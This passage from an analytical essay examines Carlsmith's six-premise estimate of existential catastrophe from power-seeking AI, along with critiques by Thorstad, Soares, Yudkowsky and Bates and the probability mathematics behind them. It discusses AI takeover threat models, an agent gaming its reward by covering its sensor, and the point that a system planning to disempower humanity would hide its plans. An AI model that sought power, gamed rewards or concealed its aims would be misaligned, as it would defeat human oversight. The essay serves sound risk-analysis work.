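He then argues against the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room still has nine, a Dreamland state will have the highest reward about 91% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If that is correct, the danger has an easy fix. But if a clever agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, the conclusion is wrong, and counting states was never a good guide to whether an agent would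 accept shutdown.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we shuffled a decent person's values over these options, three quarters of the possible results would favour a crime, but this gives us no reason to fear for the old lady. He also thinks that training, though imperfect, does much better than drawing values at random.

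An earlier version of the paper makes a similar point about a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In the model, an agent takes resources from regions it values little and uses them where it values the results more. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the designers choose those values. If they gave the region where humans live a high enough value, the agent would bring resources into it.

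These objections seem right if the theorems are meant to show by themselves that AI systems will probably disempower us. The theorems do not cover how training selects values, so one has to assume something about that to get from shuffled rewards to the behaviour of real systems.

### The best reply

Carlsmith can reply that he does not need the theorems. The reasons he gives alongside his credences for premises 3 and 4 concern training methods and careless deployment, and he mentions no theorem in them.

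His argument also requires less than Thorstad's third claim. Premise 4 is that some deployed systems will seek power, which could be true even if most would not. And a credence of 40% in premise 3 does not imply that anybody has established it, because a claim can be fairly probable even when the argument for it falls short of proof.

Thorstad also answers the informal case. He accepts that systems learn unintended goals, and gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he doubts that such mistakes would become catastrophic in systems that understand morality as well as language models already do. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

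This is weak evidence, because a system can understand morality without being motivated by it. Thorstad himself remarks that a system bent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans, so we would expect much the same answer from a dangerous system as from a safe one. This reply defends premise 3 against the objection, but it does not show that 40% is the right figure.

### How far should the premise fall?

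If Thorstad is right about the theorems, anyone who believed premise 3 partly because of them should now believe it less. One way to calculate the new credence is to divide the person's current odds by the factor by which the theorems originally raised them. The table starts from 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and leaves the other premises unchanged.

| Factor by which the theorems had raised the odds | New credence in premise 3 | New headline estimate |
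|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | 40% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.8% |

The criticism does not show which row is correct. Carlsmith's stated reasons suggest a factor close to 1, while a reader persuaded by the theorems might need a factor of 4. Thorstad does not offer his own credence. The 2024 version concludes only that the theorems do not provide "strong direct support" for the argument, which is compatible with every row.

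The method also works poorly for theorems. Unlike ordinary evidence, a theorem is equally probable whether safe systems are hard or easy to build, because it is true either way. The factor can therefore only describe how much a particular person changed their mind after reading the proof, and few people record that.

Asking people how much weight they put on such arguments doesn't help much. Hadshar counts formal proofs among the reasons to expect power-seeking. One of the six AI researchers she interviewed gave theoretical or conceptual arguments perhaps 60% of the weight and empirical examples 40%, but said they were "pulling this out of the air a little bit". Even if the 60% were accurate, we would not know how much of it was for formal proofs.

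It is also unclear which premise should get a lower probability. Thorstad explicitly treats the premises as unconditional, but Carlsmith does not. If AI systems are less inclined to seek power than people feared, safe ones should be easier to build, which lowers the probability of premise 3. Carlsmith's probability for premise 4 already assumes that premise 3 is true, so lowering it for the same reason mostly counts the objection twice. Halving both probabilities would cut the headline estimate to 1.3%.

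Thorstad's point about how far agents would go is more relevant to premise 5. Carlsmith considers systems that still seek power in unintended ways but no longer have any tendency to harm people directly. Such systems might do a lot of damage but stop well short of taking over.

### Opacity

An estimate is opaque when a reader cannot reconstruct the number from the stated reasons. All of Carlsmith's credences are somewhat opaque. Someone could accept all his reasoning about premise 3 and still choose 25% or 60%.

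His revision to above 10% is much more opaque, since the note announcing it included no breakdown. It seems he must have raised his probability for at least one premise after the second, because certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, and certainty about premises 1 and 2 only to 9.9%. A natural guess is that he had come to expect the relevant systems sooner, but that would not be enough to explain the revision.

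Even that does not quite follow, because he had earlier suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises. If the new total includes this addition, the first two premises could account for the whole rise. A reader of the note therefore cannot tell whether he became more worried about the difficulty of building safe systems, or whether Thorstad's criticism bears on the change.

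### When two people read a premise differently

Carlsmith publishes the components of his estimate because they show where two people differ, which is a good reason, though a limited one. If he and the imaginary second author compared their lists, they would see that they disagree by a factor of two about premise 3 even though their totals match.

Two people's credences in a premise can be compared only if both people mean the same thing by it. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that people who disagree about one of his premises may not have the same thing in mind. Thorstad, for example, simplifies by calling a system misaligned if its goals are undesirable from a human perspective, so a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. Carlsmith's premise 3 concerns only systems that would seek power in unintended ways, and a system like that might never do so.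 If Carlsmith and Thorstad gave different credences to "alignment is difficult", part of the gap could come from how each defines misalignment.

The wording can even lead people with the same beliefs to give different credences. Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that a safe system will cost more than ten times as much to build as an unsafe one, and a 40% chance that it will cost between two and ten times as much. Anna takes "much harder" to mean more than ten times the cost, so she gives premise 3 a credence of 20%. Ben takes it to mean more than twice the cost, so he gives it 60%.

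They also agree that the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 90% if safety costs more than ten times as much, and 40% in the middle range. Anna therefore gives premise 4 a credence of 90%, and Ben gives it 57%, the average over the cases he includes. They now appear to disagree widely on two premises, although they agree about every underlying probability. Multiplying their credences in the two premises gives 18% for Anna and 34% for Ben, because Anna's chain leaves out the damage done in the middle range.

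Carlsmith suggests that the overall probability of disempowerment is less ambiguous than the premises. That may be true when someone estimates it directly, but when they calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the premises, the ambiguity of the premises carries over to the result. Anna and Ben would find the mistake only if they asked each other what "much harder" meant. Once they agreed on a cost, they would write down the same numbers.

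## Checking the chain of steps: conditions, missing routes and the number of steps

Anna and Ben could agree on what every premise means and still combine their probabilities badly. They might forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, or overlook another route to the same outcome. Some critics also think that the number of steps itself biases the final estimate.

### Steps that share a cause

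Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and there is a 50% chance that governments will be bad at controlling new technology. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if they are bad at it and a 20% chance if they are good at it. The steps are otherwise independent.

If governments are bad, each of the three steps has an 80% chance, so the probability of all three is 0.8³, or 51.2%. If governments are good, each step has a 20% chance, and the probability of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability is the average, 26%. Multiplying the overall 50% chance of each step gives only 12.5%, because it treats the steps as independent.

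The chain rule gives the same answer if each probability takes account of the steps before it:

- The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, that is evidence of bad governments, whose probability rises from 50% to 80%.
- The second step then has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If it happens too, the probability of bad governments rises to 94%.
- The third step has a chance of about 76.5%, and 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765 is 26%.

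The mistake gets worse as the chain gets longer. With six such steps, multiplying 50% figures gives 1.6%, when the correct answer is 13.1%.

Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. If the first step frightens people into taking precautions, the second becomes less likely. Carlsmith's premise 5 could raise or lower the probability of later steps, since a trillion dollars of damage might finally make governments act, or it might show that they had ignored every earlier warning. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, expects governments to learn little from such damage. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he describes Covid-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bets that governments will not even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous.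 In his replies, Carlsmith called this example fairly compelling, but he thought the backlash would be extreme if an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people. He was also considering revising premise 5, because trillion-dollar damage and a total loss of control might occur together more often than he had assumed.

One way to find out whether an estimator has really conditioned on an earlier step is to ask how likely the later step would be if the earlier one failed. The overall probability of B has to be a weighted average of the two cases:

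P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

Carlsmith published enough to do this for one pair of premises. He gives premise 3 a 40% chance if there are strong incentives to build the systems, and 35% in his three-premise version, which leaves incentives out. He gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so his probability for premise 3 without them must be 15% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). That fits his explanation that, without strong incentives, unsafe systems would less often look attractive enough to deploy, so he seems to have thought about the condition for this pair.

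Other shared causes are harder to handle. Carlsmith admits that it may be difficult to imagine properly how one's views would change if the earlier premises came true. When Soares pressed him on this, he suggested three things that might link the premises: very rapid AI progress, general incompetence in how society responds, and the leading pessimists being right about AI in general. The last works differently from the governments in the example, because whether safe systems are hard to build probably has little causal connection with whether society responds well. But if the pessimists turned out to be right about how hard safe systems are to build, we should trust them more about how society will respond.

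### Routes that skip a premise

Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound, even for his own narrow question of whether power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The reason is that the full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises are true) + P(catastrophe with at least one premise false)

His 5.1% is only the first part of the total probability, which also includes routes to catastrophe that don't meet all his premises. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so, or deploy one by accident even though nobody found deploying it attractive. A system might also seek power without having all the abilities that premise 1 requires.

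The second part cannot be negative, so anyone who accepts all six credences must accept a total of at least 5.1%. That minimum depends on the credences, so someone who thinks they are too high can still put the total at 1%.

Carlsmith thinks the second part is small. Almost any takeover by power-seeking AI would involve a trillion dollars of damage, a complete loss of control and a ruined future, so a catastrophe is unlikely if any of the last three premises is false. Missing routes would therefore mostly be cases where at least one of the first three premises is false. His credences imply a 79% chance that this is so. He adds only a percentage point or two for missing routes, which implies that the chance of catastrophe when one of the first three premises is false averages between 1.3% and 2.5%.

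Some readers will find that too low. Those 79 percentage points include 31 in which the systems exist and people want them, but safe ones are not much harder to build. If carelessness still created a 10% chance of catastrophe in those cases, this route alone would add 3.1 points. Carlsmith calls his adjustment "especially unprincipled".

Experiments suggest that people underestimate whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that would not start, into branches. They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 such failures and divide them among seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Another group of mechanics got a tree with three of the branches missing. They should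 have moved all the missing cases into "all other problems", but that branch grew by only about half as much as it should have. If the missing branches had accounted for 40 cases, for example, the mechanics would have put about 20 of them in "all other problems" and the rest in the named branches that remained. People who were not mechanics did considerably worse.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that people do not think of causes the tree does not show, that they are unsure which causes a branch covers, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They found that the first was the main reason and the second contributed.

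The mechanics had presumably repaired cars with the missing faults. Nobody has similar experience of AI catastrophes, so Carlsmith's addition for missing routes could easily be too small. But we cannot use the experiment to estimate by how much, because the mechanics divided 100 cars that had already failed to start among possible causes, while Carlsmith has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is in the first place.

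### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who multiply many probabilities usually get an answer that is much too low, for three reasons. They don't condition enough, or at all, on the earlier steps. They ignore other routes to the outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so enough steps will make anything look improbable. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more steps.

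Avoiding extreme probabilities for individual steps can make the total much too low. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and we split it into ten equally probable steps, each step needs a probability of about 99%. Someone who never assigns any step more than 90% cannot get a total above 35%.

Yudkowsky's main example is an article by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1 in 64, which Silver reported as 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote his criticism, Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

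Trump went on to win the nomination, which alone would prove little because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, although the markets also reflected months of news that Silver didn't have.

Much of the gap disappears if we condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier ones. If Silver had assumed that Trump had the same unknown chance of surviving every stage, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, he would still have given the first stage 50%. But each success would have been evidence that Trump was a strong candidate, and the later stages would have had probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. (This is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repeated trials.) The product is 1/7, or about 14%, nine times Silver's figure. After four successes, the chance of surviving the last two stages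 would have been 71%. This is close to the markets' 74% partly by luck, since the stages were not really alike.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used many steps to estimate the chance that people frozen at death would one day be revived (cryonics). Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to his original post had explained. He had also considered other routes, and gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, less than a 0.1% chance. He was not looking for a low number either, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

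He conceded that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. An early version of his model also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this.

Kaufman defends the method by pointing to businesses, which often use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and paying. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step. Its success shows that the arithmetic works with good conditional probabilities, not that people can produce good ones by imagining futures they have never seen. A recollection quoted in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post is more relevant. A former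 participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, said that its best forecasters broke questions into steps all the time.

The name "fallacy" is misleading. One commenter under the post asked whether the mistake is splitting an event into steps or making one of the three errors while doing so. Splitting can't be the mistake, since the chain rule follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. If Carlsmith's six credences are right, their product is the right probability that all six premises are true, and the same would hold for any number of premises. A critic therefore has to say which credence is too low or which route is missing. Carlsmith also points out that using fewer steps is risky, because a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

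### Why listing routes has the opposite effect

Listing separate ways for a disaster to happen can exaggerate its probability for the same reason that a long chain of steps can understate it. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 0.1% chance, the total risk is about 1%. But someone reluctant to give any route less than 1% will arrive at nearly 10%. People rarely write this calculation down. More often they say that a risk is high because there are so many ways for it to happen, without saying how likely each one is.

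When there are separate routes to catastrophe, a shared cause has the opposite effect and lowers the total probability. If each of the three 50% steps in the earlier example were enough to cause a catastrophe on its own, treating them as independent would give a total of 87.5%. The correct figure would be 74%, because the steps tend to happen or not happen together.

Experiments confirm that people judge something more probable when its parts are listed. When Fischhoff and colleagues showed people one branch of the fault tree as two separate branches, people judged it more important. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found the same effect in many other judgements. People think a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more probable than a death from "natural causes", though the two are the same. Doctors at Stanford made this mistake about a hypothetical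 emergency patient.

Tversky and Koehler tried to rule out the possibility that people treat the list as a hint from the experimenter. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no information about family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

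They also found that people judge an event less probable when the components of the alternative are listed. This may help to explain the multiple-stage fallacy. Each of Carlsmith's six premises could be false, so someone who reads them all has also read six ways to avoid the catastrophe. This explanation is tentative, because the experiments used lists of causes, not chains of steps. Later experimenters found that listing untypical examples of a category can make the whole category seem less probable. When people give different answers to two descriptions of the same event, the difference alone does not show which answer is better.

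### Does safety or catastrophe need more to go right?

Soares thinks Carlsmith should have applied the chain to survival rather than catastrophe, because survival needs several things to go right. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity can survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers approach the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%. Soares says these are not his own numbers.

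Carlsmith had already reversed his argument in a different way in an appendix. He listed how each premise might fail, starting with a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, and found a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. This result was inevitable because he had simply subtracted each original probability from 100%. Soares objects that avoiding catastrophe now requires only one of six claims to be true, so someone who gave each claim a 50% probability would be more than 98% confident of safety. Carlsmith agrees that the exercise was not meant to answer this objection. He wanted to correct for the feeling that giving any claim a low probability is more rigorous.

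His reply to the survival chain is that humanity doesn't strictly need all three things. We might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent group of researchers might still solve an easy version of the problem. So the survival chain has missing routes too, and 22.5% is a lower bound on survival just as 5.1% is a lower bound on catastrophe. The two chains are compatible. Someone who accepted every number in both could put the risk anywhere from 5.1% to 77.5%, because neither chain describes the futures that make up the other 72.4%.

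Another of Carlsmith's reviewers made the related objection that the premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system will take over, when humanity needs to reach a position where nobody will deploy such a system. If ten companies each have a 95% chance of keeping their systems safe, and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. But if they all use the same method, which works either for everyone or for no one, the chance is 95%. Carlsmith accepted that his report could have emphasised the need to reach such a position. He resisted a broader proposal to estimate the chance of a very good future, because that would involve misuse of AI and many other dangers he was not trying to assess.

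He also argued that we cannot choose freely between the two kinds of chain, because some outcomes require many separate things to happen. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Any sensible estimate of that has to multiply the probabilities of the separate events. A chief executive's detailed plan for her company is different, because she can push for each step herself and the steps are more likely to succeed or fail together.

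Soares agrees that arguments come in both kinds. So he and Carlsmith disagree about what happens if nothing in particular goes right, and rearranging the premises cannot settle that. Soares expects dangerous systems to arrive soon and to kill everyone unless several difficult things go well. Carlsmith thinks that several hopeful possibilities, such as slower progress, safety being easier to achieve or a strong reaction to early accidents, together give a good chance of survival.

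### Carlsmith's shorter version

If Carlsmith's estimate depended mainly on the number of steps, using fewer steps should raise it. Someone who gave every step 50% would get 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures and close to their geometric mean. But a range that wide would also include many estimates that people reached for good reasons.

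Carlsmith's three-premise version uses probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%, so using fewer steps did not raise his estimate. The geometric mean of his probabilities fell from 61% in the longer version to 36%, so he was not just giving every step a comfortable number near the middle.

This is less reassuring because he already knew the first answer when he worked out the second. He says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent and had got used to thinking in terms of six premises, and he doubts that the exercise removes much bias.

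Soares tried the same thing on himself. With three premises he gave 85, 95 and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six he gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer version came out lower, but he had predicted this before he started, and he was rounding to the nearest 5%. If he had rounded one of the 95% figures in the six-premise version up to 100%, the gap would have shrunk by almost half.

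A better experiment would use people who had never seen either version. Researchers could randomly divide them into three groups, then give the first group the three premises, give the second the six premises, and ask the third directly for the chance of catastrophe. If the group with six premises gave much lower overall estimates than the group with three, the number of steps would be affecting the answer. The researchers still would not know which group was closest to the truth.

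## Varying the inputs and combining uncertain ranges

Carlsmith gave all six credences in multiples of 5%, and he could easily have written 35% or 50% where he wrote 40%. A reader therefore needs to know the estimate's sensitivity, which is how much the final figure changes when an input or assumption changes.

### Changing one input

Halving or doubling any input to a product does the same to the result. Halving premise 3 to 20%, for example, gives 2.6%. By this measure all six premises matter equally. But they differ in how far they can rise before reaching 100%, so it is more useful to shift each one by the same number of percentage points, and then to set it to 100%.

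| Premise and credence | Total if ten points lower | Total if ten points higher | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems become possible (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives (80%) | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses power (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
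| 6. Existential catastrophe (95%) | 4.6% | Impossible | 5.4% |

A ten-point change matters most in premises 3 and 5, because it is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%. Disputing one premise still cannot raise the total from 5% to a very high figure. Certainty about premises 1, 3 and 5 would raise it to 49.4%, and no other set of three would raise it further. Anyone who reaches 50% using these six premises must therefore disagree with Carlsmith about at least four of them.

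### Changing several inputs

Changing one premise at a time makes the estimate look more stable than it is. A ten-point change to one premise keeps the total between 3.9% and 6.4%. But if the first five credences all fall by ten points, to 55, 70, 30, 55 and 30%, the total is 1.8%, and if they all rise by ten points, it is 12.0%. A reasonable person could hold either set of credences, and the totals differ by a factor of almost seven.

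Carlsmith's range, from about 1% to about 40%, is wider still. Six credences of 46% multiply to about 1%, and six of 86% to about 40%. He remarks that the variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying, and a weighted average supports this. Suppose he gave a 10% chance to each end of the range being right and an 80% chance to 5%. His overall credence should then be 8.1%, because 40% is much further above 5% than 1% is below it.

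His central estimate also drifts between about 1% and 10% with his mood, so any single published figure partly reflects his mood that day, and it makes no sense to argue over whether the right figure is 4% or 6%. An estimator could at least repeat the exercise on several days, without looking at the earlier answers, and publish all the results.

### Drawing the inputs from ranges

Setting every input low and then every input high gives the two ends of a range, but doesn't show how likely those ends are. Analysts can try to estimate this with a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst chooses a distribution of possible values for each component, draws one value at random from each, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Carlsmith tried a rough version and got a somewhat narrower range than 1% to 40%, since independent draws are seldom all low or all high. He warned that this method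 misses some of the correlations between premises.

In a small enough case, we can list every combination instead of simulating. Suppose each of Carlsmith's first five credences should be either 20 points lower or 20 points higher, with equal probability, so that premise 1 is either 45% or 85%, and so on. There are 32 combinations, and their products run from 0.46% to 24.7%. Of these products, 23 are below 5.1%. The median is about 3.5%, but the mean is still 5.1%.

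This is no accident. Let X and Y be two uncertain inputs. X takes the value xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and Y takes the value yⱼ with probability qⱼ. If they are independent, the pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) has probability pᵢqⱼ. Writing E for the mean, we get:

E[XY] = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼxᵢyⱼ = (Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ) × (Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ) = E[X] × E[Y]

The same step works for a third or fourth independent input, so the mean of the product is always the product of the means. Widening the ranges doesn't change the mean of the product if each input's mean stays the same.

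The median usually falls because low values have a bigger proportional effect than high ones. Lowering one credence from 40% to 20% halves the product, while raising another from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5, so doing both leaves three quarters of the original. A few combinations of mostly high values keep the mean up. The median can rise if each input is usually above its mean. For example, if two inputs each have a 10% chance of being zero and are otherwise 55.6%, each has a mean of 50%, but the median of their product is 31%, not 25%.

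When the inputs are not independent, the formula needs another term:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. In the example, suppose the five credences are either all too low or all too high. Only two products are then possible, 0.46% and 24.7%. Their mean is 12.6%, so correlation alone more than doubles the estimated risk.

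Adding this increase to a chain whose credences are already properly conditional would count the shared cause twice. In the earlier example of governments that may be bad at controlling technology, the first two steps each had an overall probability of 50%, and their covariance is 0.09. The chance of both is therefore 0.25 + 0.09, or 34%. The chain rule gives the same 34% as 0.5 × 0.68, because raising the second step from 50% to 68% already accounts for the shared cause. If Carlsmith conditioned well, 5.1% is the right mean for his chain, and drawing the steps independently distorts only the spread.

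### The Drake equation

The best-known use of this kind of simulation is to study the Fermi paradox. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" People often frame it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable.

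Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor, as if it were certain. In their simplified example, each of nine factors could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star is one in a billion. We should then expect 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

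The mean number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, as the proof implies. But the median falls to about nine, and the number is close to zero often enough that seeing no other civilisations would not be very surprising.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates. They collected the values that dozens of earlier researchers had given for each factor, picked one value per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting numbers of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% of them were below one. They think even this understates the uncertainty, because on their reading of the science, the fraction of planets on which life begins is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude.

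### Bates's 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran an essay contest about its views on AI. The fund put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% if someone builds advanced AI, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction. Bates (2022) entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which uses the method of Sandberg and colleagues to argue that the risk is probably below 3%.

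Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people with an interest in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises with two changes. He told people to assume that advanced AI had been invented, and he added a step to exclude cases where somebody deliberately uses it to cause a catastrophe. For each of 5,000 artificial forecasters, he then picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. To average them, he converted each product to odds, took the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), and converted the result back to a probability, which was 1.6%.

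His explanation is that low and high answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. This is a good explanation of why the median falls, but it gives no reason for the mean to fall, and in his data the mean did not. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65%, close to the 9.74% obtained by multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions. Bates attributed the small difference to missing answers.

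Bates contrasts his 1.6% with the 18.7% he got by averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the six averages. He attributes the drop to taking uncertainty into account, but most of it can be reproduced without any simulation. He used the geometric mean of odds both times, and the result depends heavily on when it is applied. It gives a higher average than the arithmetic mean for steps that most people think likely (91% instead of 74.5% for answers of 50% and 99%) and a lower one for products, most of which are small. Multiplying each respondent's six answers first and then taking the geometric mean of odds of the products gives about 2.3%.

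When Bates asked the survey's respondents directly for the overall probability, their answers averaged 23.2% by the same rule, ten times the 2.3% implied by their estimates for the individual steps. The biases that Yudkowsky described may have distorted the step estimates, or people may exaggerate when they answer in one go. No method of averaging can show which of the two answers to trust.

Mixing the answers at random also creates forecasters unlike the real ones. Only 10 of the 42 respondents (24%) put any step below 10%, but they gave 19 such answers between them. Random mixing spreads these answers out, so at least 37% of the artificial forecasters receive one. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It is also sensitive to extreme opinions. When he removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

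### Which average?

Readers of the essay objected mainly to the geometric mean. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, is about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9.1%.

Suppose one box holds 100 balls, 1 of them black, and another holds 100 balls, 50 of them black. Somebody tosses a coin to choose a box and draws a ball from it. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that the ball is black is 25.5%. A person who insisted the chance was 9.1% would be willing to sell for $15 a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is black, and would lose an average of $10.50 per ticket.

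If Bates's 5,000 products are the risks in 5,000 equally likely worlds, then, as with the boxes, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean. That mean cannot be 1.6%, because about 5% of these worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when the 1% and the 50% are two people's opinions about the same event. It reflects how extreme a small probability is. If the first person lowers her estimate from 1% to 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, although her new figure is a thousand times smaller. The geometric mean also treats shared evidence consistently. If both people learn something that doubles the odds, the pooled figure becomes 16.7% whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, it becomes 34.3% if they update first and 40.6% if they pool first.

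Despite these advantages, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other answers are, so Bates had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. As a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. This pooling rule makes sense when respondents are about equally well informed and choose extreme figures carefully, which is a lot to assume of an online survey.

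The geometric mean of odds is one reasonable way to combine several people's forecasts into one. But once a decision-maker has a range of possible risks and a weight for each, she needs the arithmetic mean to place a bet or calculate an expected benefit. If a programme would prevent the catastrophe in every case, its expected benefit is the mean probability, not the median, multiplied by what is at stake.

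Bates did not much mind which average people preferred, because he thought any single figure hid what mattered. In the discussion he compared the problem to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If you learn that the risk is 50% when a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% when he didn't, it makes sense to find out who did the wiring. Similarly, he wanted funders to investigate whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

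This argument is good when the spread corresponds to some fact that an investigation could uncover, but we can't tell from Bates's survey whether it does. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on an unpredictable event that is as likely as not. Another might answer 50% because he thinks safe AI is either easy to build or nearly impossible, and cannot tell which. Research could greatly help the second respondent but not the first, even though their answers are identical. Bates found that a random mixture of his respondents' answers gives less than 3% about half the time. Concluding from this that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3% requires a further argument.

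### An interactive version

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an online model of Carlsmith's premises, built by the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR). Users set six sliders and see the running product. They can compare their answers with those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, whose median total is about 9%. The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise and carry the spread through to the total. With one such setting, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%, and one in twenty would put it above 27%.

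The most instructive control widens the spread around a single person's credences. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, the median falls to about 0.75% as the spread grows, much as it did for Bates, while the mean falls only slightly. The mean falls only because the model holds each input's median fixed. When the MTAIR team held each input's mean fixed instead, the overall mean did not change.

They also point out that the effect reverses when the question is about survival instead of catastrophe. If humanity survives only by solving six problems, more uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival, so the world seems more dangerous. If the 32 combinations above are read as chances of survival, their mean is 5.1% and their median is 3.5%, so the mean risk is 94.9% and the median risk is 96.5%. Being less sure of the inputs cannot make the world safer under one description and more dangerous under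 another. The mean avoids this contradiction because the added uncertainty doesn't change it under either description.

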